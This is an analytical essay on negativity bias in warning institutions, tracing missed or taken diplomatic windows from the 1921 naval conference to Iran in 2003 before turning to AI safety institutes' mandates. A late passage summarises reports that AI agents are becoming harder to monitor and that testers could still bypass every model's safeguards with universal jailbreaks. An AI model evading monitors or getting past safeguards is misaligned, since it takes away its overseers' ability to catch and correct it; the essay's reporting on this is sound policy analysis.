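If hostile acts are normal between two rival states or companies, the rarity argument implies that an unbiased observer would study friendly acts more closely, because those are the rare ones. An observer who ignored them would look biased. However, a friendly gesture is often easy to make and may be a trick, which makes it less informative than its rarity suggests.

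Another criticism is that "good" and "bad" are not fixed properties of events. *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things* (Farsides, 2020), an interview with Baumeister, raises the philosopher Jennifer Corns's question of what makes an event good or bad. Being criticised, for instance, can be painful but need not be. News about AI can be ambiguous in the same way. When a company announces that its new model has a dangerous capability, this is bad news about the model but good news about the company's candour, and an analyst might record only the bad news.

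### From individuals to foreign policy

Johnson and Tierney (2019), in *Bad World*, apply this research to international politics. They argue that negativity bias works before, during and after conflicts, and that it leads states to miss opportunities for cooperation. This is the closest the psychological literature comes to the claim that AI risk warning institutions overlook windows of opportunity for coordination.

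Before a conflict, leaders exaggerate threats and discount reassurance. Johnson and Tierney cite the political scientist Deborah Larson, who found that states fixate on signs of danger and often ignore a rival's favourable behaviour. The Soviet Union cut its conventional forces in the 1950s and 1960s, but Washington's opinion of Soviet motives did not improve. British officials in the 1930s overestimated the likely damage from German air raids by a factor of 25.

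During a conflict, leaders are *loss averse*, meaning they mind a loss more than they would welcome an equal gain, and gamble to avoid it. This also makes bargaining harder, because each side values what it gives up more than what it receives. Suppose two AI companies could each give up 10 units of revenue in return for restraint by the other that is worth 15. Both would gain 5, but if each counts its own loss double, the deal looks to each like a loss of 5, so both refuse.

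After a conflict, leaders learn more from failure than from success. In a book by the historian Ernest May on how American officials used history, Johnson and Tierney counted 105 occasions on which decision-makers drew a parallel with the past. In 87 of them (83%), the parallel was with a failure they wanted to avoid repeating.

That figure is striking but has no baseline. Officials in a crisis have good reason to ask what went wrong last time, and May's choice of episodes could have affected the count. Johnson and Tierney's claim that states seldom underestimate threats is also hard to test, because a danger that leaders averted can look exaggerated afterwards. The weak American response to warnings about al-Qaeda before September 2001 is a substantial counterexample.

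They also consider whether leaders overweight bad news on purpose, as a sensible precaution. They argue that if so, archives should show leaders deciding to do this, but they found little or no such evidence. This test seems too strict, because an organisation can acquire cautious habits from its rules, or from what happened to careless officials in the past, without anyone writing down a decision to be cautious.

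### Germany and the First World War

Johnson and Tierney's main case is Germany before, during and after the First World War. In 1914 German leaders believed that France and Russia were closing in on them. Russia had just adopted a plan to enlarge its army by 40% by 1917, and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted war before it was too late. Yet Germany had the strongest army in the world and made more steel than Britain, France and Russia combined (17.6 million tons against 17.1 million in 1913). German leaders also overlooked how much their rivals were reacting to Germany. France, for example, extended military service after a German bill had added 117,000 men to the peacetime army.

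German leaders did have reasons to worry, however. By Johnson and Tierney's own figures, Germany and Austria-Hungary together had only 61% of the gross national product of the opposing powers. There is decent evidence that German leaders exaggerated the threat, but historians have to judge how much fear was reasonable, and experiments can't settle that.

German leaders rarely explored diplomatic ways out of isolation, which is the part of the case most relevant to windows. Britain had escaped its own isolation after the Boer War of 1899–1902 by settling boundary disputes with the United States, allying with Japan and reaching an understanding with France. Johnson and Tierney blame Germany's inaction partly on negativity bias, but they do not show that France or Russia would have accepted a German offer, so this may have been a false window.

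German leaders did notice some opportunities. Moltke thought there was a window in which Germany could still win a war. An adviser whose only job was to find opportunities might have encouraged him.

After the war reached a stalemate, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, despite the risk of bringing in the United States. In 1918 it launched a huge offensive in which it suffered 700,000 casualties, without seriously considering a defensive strategy and a negotiated peace. These gambles fit loss aversion, but Johnson and Tierney also report another explanation, that German leaders feared a peace without gains would set off a revolution. A gamble that was reckless for the country may have been reasonable for them personally. After the defeat, several hundred officers studied what had gone wrong and the army eventually adopted a new doctrine, so paying attention to failure helped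 it, at least in the narrow military sense.

Johnson and Tierney call the case a "plausibility probe", a check on whether an idea deserves further testing. The case shows that the bias could explain this kind of catastrophe, but not how often it causes states to lose agreements.

### From people to institutions

The argument is weakest where it applies laboratory findings about individuals to governments. Johnson and Tierney see little reason to think that leaders lack the biases of ordinary people, and they expect stress to make those biases worse. They add that open debate can correct a bias, and that Germany's generals faced little such debate. So the same bias can produce different results in different institutions.

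Feelings also do not always affect decisions. In one experiment in *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion*, 229 people watched either a negative or a neutral news video. The negative video clearly worsened people's mood, but across the experiments, negative news did not make participants more averse to risk or ambiguity.

An institution could, however, reward threat reports even if nobody in it is especially anxious. In the experiments in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, participants saw passing on information about threats as a sign of competence. One version of a text about an Amazon trek, for example, mentioned leeches that can cause deep burns. If ministers judge their advisers in the same way, an institute will gain more standing from frightening reports than from hopeful ones, and will learn to write more frightening ones.

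An AI safety institute has some protection against individual bias, because it tests models under fixed procedures and publishes numbers. But those procedures do not determine what it chooses to test. An institute whose founding mandate is to look for dangers would report mostly dangers even if all its staff were even-handed. The second premise, that warning institutions look for windows of opportunity less than for threats, therefore does not need support from psychology.

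The research is more relevant outside the institute. It suggests that decision-makers may discount a report of an opportunity, and that rivals may not believe each other's friendly signals. Johnson and Tierney propose, but do not test, a formal "angel's advocate" who would remind leaders that people often exaggerate threats and that past successes can be instructive.

### Overconfidence

Negativity bias might seem to contradict a large body of research finding that people are too optimistic about their abilities, their control over events and their prospects. In early August 1914, while German officials were terrified of encirclement, the Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported complete confidence in military circles. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg expected the war to last at most four months.

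Johnson and Tierney answer that people are negative about others and the world, but positive about themselves. Similarly, in survey figures that the psychologist David Myers quotes in Macmillan Learning's *A Negativity Bias Colors Our Elections—and Our Everyday Lives*, only 18% of Americans rated the national economy as good or excellent, while 73% said their own finances were at least okay.

This makes overconfidence a poor counterweight, since the two errors can reinforce each other. A government that distrusts its rival and overrates its own chances has two reasons to refuse a deal. Suppose two governments have equal chances of winning everything, and value grows as the square root of the share, as in the earlier veil-of-ignorance example. A guaranteed half share is then worth about 0.71 and the gamble 0.5, so both should prefer to share. But if each puts its own chance of winning at 75%,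 each values the gamble at 0.75 and refuses, even though their estimates add up to 150% and cannot both be right. An institute that published a sober estimate of who was ahead might do more for such an agreement than one that looked for signs of goodwill.

Overconfidence may also make warning bodies too optimistic about some risks, even if they are too gloomy about others. A company's safety team, for example, assesses its own employer's models and safeguards. If people judge themselves generously, the team may warn too little about its own company while being quite alarmed about competitors.

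### A rule for telling caution from bias

An organisation can have good reasons to focus more on threats than on opportunities. Baumeister and colleagues point out that ignoring a good possibility may lead to regret, while ignoring a danger even once may be fatal. More generally, according to *error management theory*, when one kind of mistake is much worse than another, it is better to make the milder mistake more often. For example, a fire alarm that sometimes reacts to burnt toast is better than one that misses a fire.

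A simple rule shows how far this goes. Suppose that a precaution costs *c* and averts a loss *L*, which will otherwise happen with probability *p*. The precaution is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *c*, or

*p* > *c*/*L*.

The same reasoning applies to a window of opportunity. If an attempt to use it takes resources worth *c* and success is worth *G*, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is greater than *c*/*G*.

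Suppose *c* is 1 and *L* is 100, in invented units. The threshold for acting on the threat is then 1%. An office that acted on a long series of threats, each with exactly this probability, would be wrong 99 times in 100 and still break even, so a high rate of false alarms does not prove that an office is biased.

Now suppose the loss is certain and no single precaution can stop it, but an agreement between companies would reduce it by a fifth. The agreement is worth 20, so it is worth attempting if the chance of success is above 5%. If the chance is 10%, the attempt has a net value of 0.10 × 20 − 1 = 1.

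An office that follows the rule will therefore act on threats at much lower odds than it requires for windows, which is sound caution. It would be biased if it demanded a 30% chance before reporting a window worth 20, or estimated the chance at 2% when the evidence supports 10%.

Some features of the example favour studying threats first. The agreement is worth 20 only because the loss is certain. If the loss were only 50% likely, the agreement would be worth 10, its threshold would rise to 10%, and the attempt would just break even. Valuing this kind of window therefore requires estimating the threat first. Failure may also do harm, for example if a rival learns that a company is willing to slow down and uses that to race ahead. In the original example, an extra loss of just over 1 for each failed attempt would wipe out the expected gain.

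Delay, by contrast, counts against handling threats first. Suppose the window has a 20% chance of closing each month. The chance that it is still open after three months is 0.8³, or about 51%. If the office has to spend its resources before learning whether the window is still open, a three-month delay cuts the net value from 1 to about 0.02 (0.512 × 0.10 × 20 − 1). After a fourth month, the net value is negative. An office that dealt with every threat on its list before turning to windows could lose nearly all the value of this one without ever deciding against pursuing it.

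Limited staff time makes the choice harder. If the same effort could remove a 5% chance of losing 100, it would be worth 5 on the threat and only 2 on the window, before subtracting the cost, so the office should work on the threat. But the tenth report on a threat usually adds less than the first, and when further work on threats is worth less than 2, the effort should go to the window. Larger stakes justify giving threats more attention, even most of it, but not ignoring a window that passes the same test.

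## Four historical windows: missed, disputed and taken

This reasoning can be checked against diplomatic history, because archives sometimes show, decades later, what each side would have accepted. In a few cases where rival governments might have agreed but did not, historians can now read both sides' private papers.

To call such a moment a missed opportunity, a historian has to show more than that an agreement would have been good for everyone. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, requires at least one alternative that the parties "preferred or would have preferred to nonagreement". If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values that two governments place on an outcome, there must be some deal *d* for which

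*u*₁(*d*) > *u*₁(no deal) and *u*₂(*d*) > *u*₂(no deal).

In *Anatomy of Mistrust*, Larson looked for missed agreements at five possible turning points in US-Soviet relations, beginning with the two years after Stalin's death in 1953. An agreement counts as missed only if both sides wanted one and someone could plausibly have made a different choice that would have been enough to produce it.

Larson blames mistaken distrust for many missed agreements. Larson's remedy is either a series of small agreements that let each side test the other's good faith at little risk, or unilateral concessions made as part of a consistent policy.

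The difficult part of the definition is "would have preferred", because it covers a leader who would have wanted the deal if he had understood his rival better. Including such leaders is reasonable, but what they would have wanted is hard to check. The definition also doesn't establish who was at fault for the failure, which depends on whether analysts saw the window, whether they reported it and whether anyone acted.

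### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan kept building battleships against one another. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that reasonable arguments and the economic cost had not been enough to stop them. The window opened when Britain could no longer afford the race and the Americans had little need for more naval power.

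Japan had its own reasons to stop. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that mutual cuts could benefit Japan because the American fleet would shrink too. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that his delegation said openly that it wanted to escape a defence burden that was stifling Japanese industry.

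Politicians found this window without help from intelligence. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap specific existing ones, and hold their fleets to a fixed ratio. Hughes had kept the plan so secret that Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, had to work out his country's policy while waiting to reply.

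Intelligence helped the Americans negotiate the terms. Herbert Yardley ran the Black Chamber, a codebreaking bureau for the State Department and the Army. It broke the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference and deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the U.S. Army. Hughes wanted tonnage in the ratio 5-5-3 for America, Britain and Japan, while Tokyo wanted 5-5-3.5. In a telegram of 28 November, Tokyo told its delegates to try for a ratio in between and, if they had to, accept the American figure in return for limits on fortifications in the Pacific. Yardley's staff read the telegram, and the American negotiators held out for 5-5-3.

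The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. Japan wanted a ratio that would have given it 367,500. The extra 52,500 tons equals one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty permitted. Naval officers on both sides thought even this difference might decide whether Japan could fend off the American fleet, according to Ferris (2016), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*.

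Ferris doubts that the codebreaking was decisive. Britain and America both demanded 5-5-3 and had strong bargaining positions, and the *New York Times* had guessed how far Japan would go. According to CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank, American officials in Tokyo were also sending home more than a thousand pages of telegrams a month, and the ambassador added a daily report on the Japanese press and political leaders. If Hughes had not known Japan's limit, he might have settled for a slightly worse ratio, but he would probably still have secured a treaty.

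Reading Japan's telegrams also did not give the United States a lasting advantage. Ferris points out that Japan, the weakest of the three powers, would have fallen much further behind if the race had continued, and that it scrapped far fewer ships than the others. The Americans then declined to pay for all the ships they were allowed, and their real position fell almost to 5-4-3.

The later Geneva conference of 1927, where the powers tried to limit cruisers, collapsed even though British codebreakers could read all the major American and Japanese systems. Britain offered to extend the 5-5-3 ratio to cruisers, but at a tonnage that no American government would pay for, and Japan insisted on 3.5 rather than 3 for the lighter ships. Good intelligence can reveal a deal that both sides would accept, but no such deal seems to have existed at Geneva.

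At the Washington conference, the window was real, the governments used it, and the intelligence service gave its country's negotiators the help they needed. Yardley's work was opportunity analysis in the competitive sense, since it helped one side get more out of an agreement that the others also wanted.

### Multiple-warhead missiles, 1968–70

In the late 1960s the United States was developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that travel on one missile and then separate to hit different targets. Before MIRVs, an attacker needed several weapons to be sure of destroying each enemy missile, and would run out before destroying them all. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, neither side therefore wanted to strike first.

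Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos, has nothing left and faces 500 surviving missiles. With three warheads per missile, 667 missiles are enough to destroy all 1,000 silos, and the attacker keeps 333. In a crisis each side would then have a reason to fire first.

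A ban on MIRVs was much easier to verify before testing had finished. One senator explained in a speech in the Congressional Record that each country could count the other's missile launchers with its own surveillance systems, but could not see how many warheads were inside a missile. Once MIRVs were in service, checking a ban would require detailed inspections on the other side's territory. Flight tests were visible from outside, so each side could check compliance with a test ban without those inspections. The United States first flew a MIRV system in August 1968 and began deploying one in 1970, which left less than two years to agree on a ban.

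Many people saw this at the time. In the early summer of 1969, Senator Edward Brooke and more than 40 other senators proposed negotiating a mutual moratorium on testing and deployment. In the House, the Congressional Record (1969) for 28 July lists a resolution by Florence Dwyer that sought an agreement with the Soviet Union and the suspension of test flights. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings that July and August, and its report had sections on the "point of no return" and on how either side might cheat. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also argued with the White House over the issue.

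On 8 April 1970 Herbert York, a former head of research at the Pentagon, spoke to a Senate subcommittee about MIRVs and missile defences at what he called a "particular crucial moment" (*Statement by Herbert F. York Before the Subcommittee on Arms Control*, 1970). The next day the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution, which by then asked President Nixon to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union immediately suspend further deployment of strategic weapons. The resolution was not binding, and deployment went ahead.

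Opponents of a test ban said it was already too late. The Soviet Union had been testing its large SS-9 missile with three warheads, and Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, sent Nixon fresh intelligence on Soviet missile tests (*Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, 1969). John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, told a House committee that Moscow might deploy the three-warhead missile without further flight tests. If so, a test ban would have achieved nothing. But the three warheads could not be aimed separately, as MIRVs could. In *Why MIRV?*, Krepon calls the Soviet tests forerunners of MIRVs and accuses Laird of obscuring the difference. In 1972 Laird told senators that he had never "gotten into the semantics" of the distinction.

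The CIA's record here is rather better than the Pentagon's. In 1969 its analysts said they doubted that the SS-9's warheads were independently targetable. However, a Senate investigation later found that Richard Helms, the director, had cut a paragraph from that year's estimate of Soviet forces after one of Laird's assistants objected to it. The paragraph had said that Moscow was very unlikely to seek the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike. The State Department's intelligence bureau restored it as a dissenting footnote, so senior readers could still see the argument. Even so, an official had used pressure to keep a reassuring judgement out of the main text while a decision on arms control was pending.

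It is less clear whether Moscow would have agreed. At Vienna in April 1970, the Americans offered to ban MIRV testing and deployment, but demanded on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union had always refused. The Soviet side offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up and left the Americans with no good way to check compliance. The Soviet Union did not flight-test true MIRVs until 1973, so a test ban in 1970 would have preserved an American lead. Moscow might have accepted a test ban as part of a larger bargain, but nobody offered it such a bargain.

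Washington may not have wanted a ban either. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were counting on MIRVs to restore American nuclear superiority, and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would build its own. The first arms limitation treaty, in 1972, did not cover MIRVs. The two countries added 12,000 warheads over the next decade, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*, though not all of them resulted from the lack of a ban. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had far more MIRVs than the United States.

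In a press briefing on 3 December 1974, Kissinger said he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully when the choice was still open. *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) treats this remark as the closest he came to second-guessing his record on arms control. If he meant it, the case fits Larson's definition, because with better information he would have preferred a ban. But Arms Control Wonk (2016) argues that he and every other key participant "knew full well" what would follow. If so, they knowingly chose MIRVs over a ban, and there was no deal that both governments wanted.

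The participants' knowledge doesn't change the verdict on the warning institutions. Senators, arms control officials and outside scientists reported the window while it was open, and the White House decided not to use it. Helms was wrong to delete the paragraph, but it concerned Soviet intentions in general, and keeping it would probably not have changed Nixon's mind.

### Gorbachev, 1985–89

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. By late 1988 he had signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles and had started to withdraw Soviet troops from Afghanistan. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 over two years, without asking for anything in return. It would pull 50,000 troops out of Eastern Europe and give up 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

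A few weeks earlier, American intelligence agencies had given senior officials a joint estimate of how Moscow would approach arms control in Europe. According to the CIA's *At Cold War's End*, a collection of declassified estimates with a commentary, the agencies expected Moscow to prefer mutual cuts and thought an agreement it could accept might take years or prove impossible. They mentioned that Moscow might make a unilateral gesture, such as withdrawing some troops from Hungary. But as Savranskaya and Blanton (2008) point out in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island*, they also warned that Moscow might reorganise its forces to fight better and present this as a cut.

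While Gorbachev was speaking, Douglas MacEachin, the head of the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis, was testifying to senators behind closed doors. The transcript, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Task Force* (1988), is unusually direct evidence of why analysts might not report an opening. MacEachin had long argued that Gorbachev would have to shift resources away from the military. At the start of the session he suggested that rumours of a very large cut might be "plausible but totally unfounded", but added that he would rule nothing out. News of the 500,000-troop cut arrived while he was testifying.

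MacEachin told Senator Bill Bradley that the government had "never really looked at the Soviet Union as a political entity" in which pressure for transformation might be building. He said that if anyone inside the government had written such a study, the CIA could not have published it. People would have called for his head, and he "wouldn't have published it". If his analysts had predicted a week earlier that the Soviets would cut 500,000 troops, he said, others would have told them they were crazy. They had struggled to get even a possible cut of 50,000 to 60,000 into print "without it being hammered to death". Robert Blackwell, the senior intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, added that the agencies had disagreed about whether there would be any significant unilateral cut, even one of 20,000.

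MacEachin blamed the political environment, in which nobody was neutral about the Soviet Union. The CIA had concluded that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, could not go to war in Europe at 48 hours' notice. For a year, he said, nearly every allied intelligence official he met took him aside to ask when he would drop this "silly position". One carelessly worded sentence, saying that Soviet forces were in one respect less ready than before, "caused a furor in two continents". This fits the idea that analysts suffer more for reassuring readers than for alarming them, but it is only one manager's account. MacEachin also thought the hostile scrutiny had improved his office's work.

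His analysts could hardly have known about the cut itself. Savranskaya and Blanton show from Soviet documents that Gorbachev did not decide to make it unilateral until late October 1988. He told a very small circle of advisers, and never gave the full numbers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. In early November he warned the Politburo that if Moscow published its true military spending, "our new foreign policy will go to hell". MacEachin also believed that nobody in 1984, inside or outside government, had described the changes of the next four years even as a remote possibility. The fair criticism is therefore the narrower one that the CIA did not study whether Soviet politics might change fundamentally. Its chief Soviet analyst thought such a study would be unpublishable.

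The CIA's defenders answer that it saw a great deal. In *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, MacEachin wrote in the 1990s that his office had circulated a study in June 1988 saying there was a good chance of a significant unilateral cut in Soviet defence spending. In 1986, he wrote, it had tried to record a dissent from the joint forecast of Soviet nuclear forces because it thought Gorbachev could not pay for them and also revive the economy. Its analysts expected him to seek arms control agreements to hold down military spending. MacEachin lists 36 declassified or public documents in support, and quotes a panel of outside economists who told Congress in 1991 that most of the CIA's reports on the Soviet economy had been "accurate, illuminating, and timely".

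Much of this defence answers a different charge, that the CIA failed to foresee the Soviet collapse. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* makes a good case that the agency's Soviet office was the most worried about Gorbachev's survival, and said so flatly. But that was a warning, and an official reading it might have concluded either that there was no point in dealing with him or that there was no time to lose. The June 1988 study is better evidence, because it pointed to something the United States could have used.

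MacEachin's testimony and his later defence are compatible. His office reported the economic pressures pushing Gorbachev towards a deal, but did not explore whether he wanted a different relationship with the West.

The next delay was in the White House. George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989 and on 15 February ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union. It took longer than expected, and he presented the results in a speech on 12 May. By then the analysts had reported an opening. According to the CIA history, an estimate in December 1988 said that Gorbachev needed calm abroad, which gave the West considerable leverage over arms control and human rights. Another, in April 1989, reported general agreement that the outlook for favourable deals was good for the next five to seven years. Its "Disagreements" section explained that some analysts thought the Soviet changes were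 mostly tactical and others thought they would last. The April estimate came close to an opportunity report, since it gave the evidence, the likely duration and the main doubt.

Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, was more pessimistic. He remembered the disappointed hopes of the 1970s and feared that Gorbachev would persuade the West to disarm while leaving the Soviet military intact. The day after the speech, the Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin 'Gift' of Troop Cut* (1988) reported that military officials expected allies to become complacent. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* noted that the Soviet Union would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States, and asked whether it would disband combat units or construction troops. A separate intelligence estimate from December 1988 had found no sign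 that Gorbachev was changing the nuclear forces aimed at America. These doubts were reasonable, and Gorbachev's secrecy made them harder to resolve.

Savranskaya and Blanton argue that the pause lost at least a year of arms reductions. Moscow was ready for a treaty halving long-range nuclear forces and for withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons. Bush did not sign the treaty until 1991, and he did not order the withdrawals until that autumn. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev called the period "The Lost Year". Bush and Gorbachev did not meet again until December 1989. By then the Berlin Wall had fallen, and Gorbachev was losing the ability to deliver what he had promised.

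The evidence that Moscow wanted a deal is strong, but the length of the delay is less certain. The same documents show that the nuclear treaty had already missed its mid-1988 target under Ronald Reagan, partly because his advisers wanted to go slowly and the Navy objected to limits on its cruise missiles. Those obstacles might have held up a treaty in 1989 even under a keener president. Waiting may also have brought better terms. According to the CIA history, Bush's team demanded major concessions in return for cooperation and was "gratefully surprised" when Moscow made them.

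This is the only one of the four cases in which a warning institution was partly at fault. Before December 1988 the CIA did not examine a major possibility, and its own managers would have suppressed the result if it had. By April 1989 it had described the opening in writing, and the president and his advisers had become responsible for the delay.

### Iran's reported offer, May 2003

On 4 May 2003, less than a month after American troops took Baghdad, Tim Guldimann, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, faxed the State Department a plan for talks between Iran and the United States. Switzerland represents American interests in Iran, so this was an official channel. The short paper, called a "Roadmap", listed what each side wanted. The American aims included full openness about Iran's nuclear work, action against al-Qaeda, help in stabilising Iraq, an end to material support for Palestinian armed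 groups, and acceptance of the Arab League's plan for peace with Israel. Iran wanted access to peaceful nuclear technology and an end to sanctions and hostile American behaviour. Under the Roadmap, each side could put its aims on the agenda, so Iran was offering to discuss the American aims without promising to grant them.

The Bush administration did not reply, and complained to the Swiss that Guldimann had exceeded his role.

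The best evidence that the offer was authoritative is Guldimann's covering letter. He had worked on the paper with Sadegh Kharrazi, Iran's ambassador in Paris and a nephew of the foreign minister. Kharrazi told Guldimann that he had discussed it at length with Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, and that Khamenei agreed with 85% to 90% of it. The timing also made sense, since the United States had just overthrown the government of neighboring Iraq in three weeks. Flynt Leverett, who had recently left the National Security Council staff, and Lawrence Wilkerson, chief of staff to the secretary of state, later described the offer as serious. Trita Parsi reached the same conclusion in his book *Treacherous Alliance*, after interviewing Iranian officials.

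There are also good reasons to doubt the offer. The paper had no signature or letterhead. Khamenei's approval was hearsay, and the letter did not say which 10% to 15% he rejected. If he rejected the part about Israel and the Palestinians, the offer was much less remarkable. Guldimann had helped to write the text and badly wanted better relations. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, said later that officials could not tell Iran's ideas from Guldimann's, and that the fax did not match what Iranian diplomats told them in person. American and Iranian officials were meeting privately in Geneva that spring. Washington broke off those talks after bombings in Riyadh on 12 May, which it linked to al-Qaeda members in Iran.

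Judging by its later behaviour, Iran was probably willing to bargain over nuclear work when it felt threatened. In October 2003 it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment and accept tougher inspections, and American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. Neither fact shows that it would have abandoned its allies in Lebanon and the Palestinian territories.

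Larson's standard also requires that Washington wanted a deal. Wilkerson has said that Vice President Dick Cheney's office opposed talking to Iran at all, and some officials hoped that the regime would soon fall. If the president shared these views, even a signed letter from Khamenei might not have led to a deal.

Still, officials could have tested the offer on a small scale, as Larson recommends. An American diplomat in Geneva could have asked whether the paper represented Khamenei's position and proposed one small exchange, such as al-Qaeda prisoners for action against an Iranian opposition group based in Iraq. There is no public sign that anyone tried this after the Roadmap arrived. Whether the window was real is therefore unknown, and will probably remain so until Iran opens its archives. On the present evidence, no warning institution is to blame, because the message reached decision-makers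 within days. An intelligence assessment of who backed the message would have been useful, but if the agencies wrote one, it has not become public.

### Hindsight, famous failures and windows nobody recorded

All these judgements benefit from hindsight. The historian Melvyn Leffler has described the Cold War as "a history of lost opportunities", but he also admits in *For the Soul of Mankind* that he, like some officials, had never imagined seeing the events of 1989 in his lifetime. *Arms reduction and alternate Cold War histories* (Levine, 2015) questions how much confidence to place in counterfactual accounts of earlier arms cuts. Soviet archives can show what Gorbachev's advisers were ready to offer, but not whether the US Senate would have ratified a resulting treaty.

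One safeguard is to rely on what people wrote before the outcome was known. The multiple-warhead missile case meets this test best, because senators explained in 1969 why the window would close, five years before Kissinger expressed regret. The Gorbachev case partly meets it, with the CIA study of June 1988 and the estimate of April 1989.

Selection is a more serious problem. If rivals face 50 hopeful moments and an acceptable agreement is available in 10 of them, an office that dismisses all 50 is right 80% of the time. But if historians write only about the 10, their readers will think the office was always wrong. Few people regret the failure of the Geneva conference of 1927, and officials presumably were right to ignore many other overtures that everyone has forgotten. Four famous cases cannot show how often windows occur or how sceptical an analyst should be about the next one.

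Unrecorded windows create a bias in the opposite direction. Historians know about the proposed MIRV ban and the Iranian fax because someone saw an opening and wrote it down. When such a document exists, the blame usually falls on the decision-makers who received it. If analysts never noticed a window, historians may have no estimate, resolution or fax to find. So the fact that analysts held back in only one of these four cases is weak evidence that they rarely do. Even that case might have stayed hidden, because MacEachin spoke in a closed session and the Senate published his words only in 1992, in the record of its confirmation hearings for a new CIA director.

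## What AI safety institutes, labs and forecasters look for

Historians can find a missed window for coordination only if somebody wrote about it, so it matters what AI warning institutions are set up to record. Because these institutions publish their mandates and many of their reports, researchers can check whether they look less for windows than for threats.

This section compares documents published or in force in 2025 and 2026. For each one, it describes what the mandate names, what event leads to a report, whether the report includes favourable developments, and who receives it. The sample is illustrative and limited to prominent public documents in English. Private briefings may differ.

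An institution reports a window of opportunity only if it tells somebody that an agreement has become possible and that nobody has made it yet. Good news about safeguards doesn't count, and neither does an announcement that two governments have signed an agreement.

### Government institutes

The founders of Britain's institute asked it to minimise surprise. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was referring to surprise from "rapid and unexpected advances in AI" rather than from a rival's sudden willingness to cooperate. The mission has since become more explicit about danger. The AI Security Institute now says it exists to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". On its first anniversary, it described itself as an organisation for "understanding AI threats".

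Its listed activities include sharing findings with allies and working with developers and other governments to "shape global policymaking". An official who learned that two companies would both accept a delay could reasonably pass this on as part of that work. But the published mission doesn't include looking for such information.

The institute does report good news about technology, as in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which drew on two years of tests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that testers took about 40 times longer to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, in one model generation than in the one before. The time rose from minutes to several hours, though the institute could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. The government said the report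 was not meant to make policy recommendations or predict the future. Under those limits, the institute could report that safeguards had improved, but not that companies might now agree on a minimum standard for them.

The AI Security Institute's report of 2 December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), was much gloomier. It examined how easily overseers can catch an AI agent doing something it shouldn't. Developers commonly use a second AI model to monitor the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In May 2026 the institute had predicted that this kind of oversight would erode without effective intervention. It then tracked the properties this oversight depends on whenever it tested a model before release. Many are weakening, some faster than it expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026)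 presents these findings alongside what other organisations have reported.

This is a threat report, but it contains much of what an opportunity report would need. An agreement among developers to keep their models' reasoning readable would be easier to check while the reasoning is still readable, just as a ban on multiple-warhead missiles was easier to check before testing had finished. The institute has shown what is getting worse and that it is happening quickly. For an opportunity report, it would also need to identify which companies might accept such an agreement and on what terms. It may know something about that, since it works closely with the companies whose models it tests.

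The AI Security Institute also announces partnerships on its blog. Of five posts listed there between 21 May and 30 June 2026, two concerned cooperation with other governments: an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings, and a joint statement with Germany. Both are examples of coordination, but the institute announced them after they were complete, when there was no longer an opening to point out.

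The American centre has a more mixed mandate. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which it called "pro-innovation, pro-science" in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). According to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science and innovation policy, the department wanted CAISI to be industry's main contact in government for testing and to help develop voluntary standards. Its evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. By May 2026 a task force it leads on national security testing included more than 10 agencies, according to NIST.

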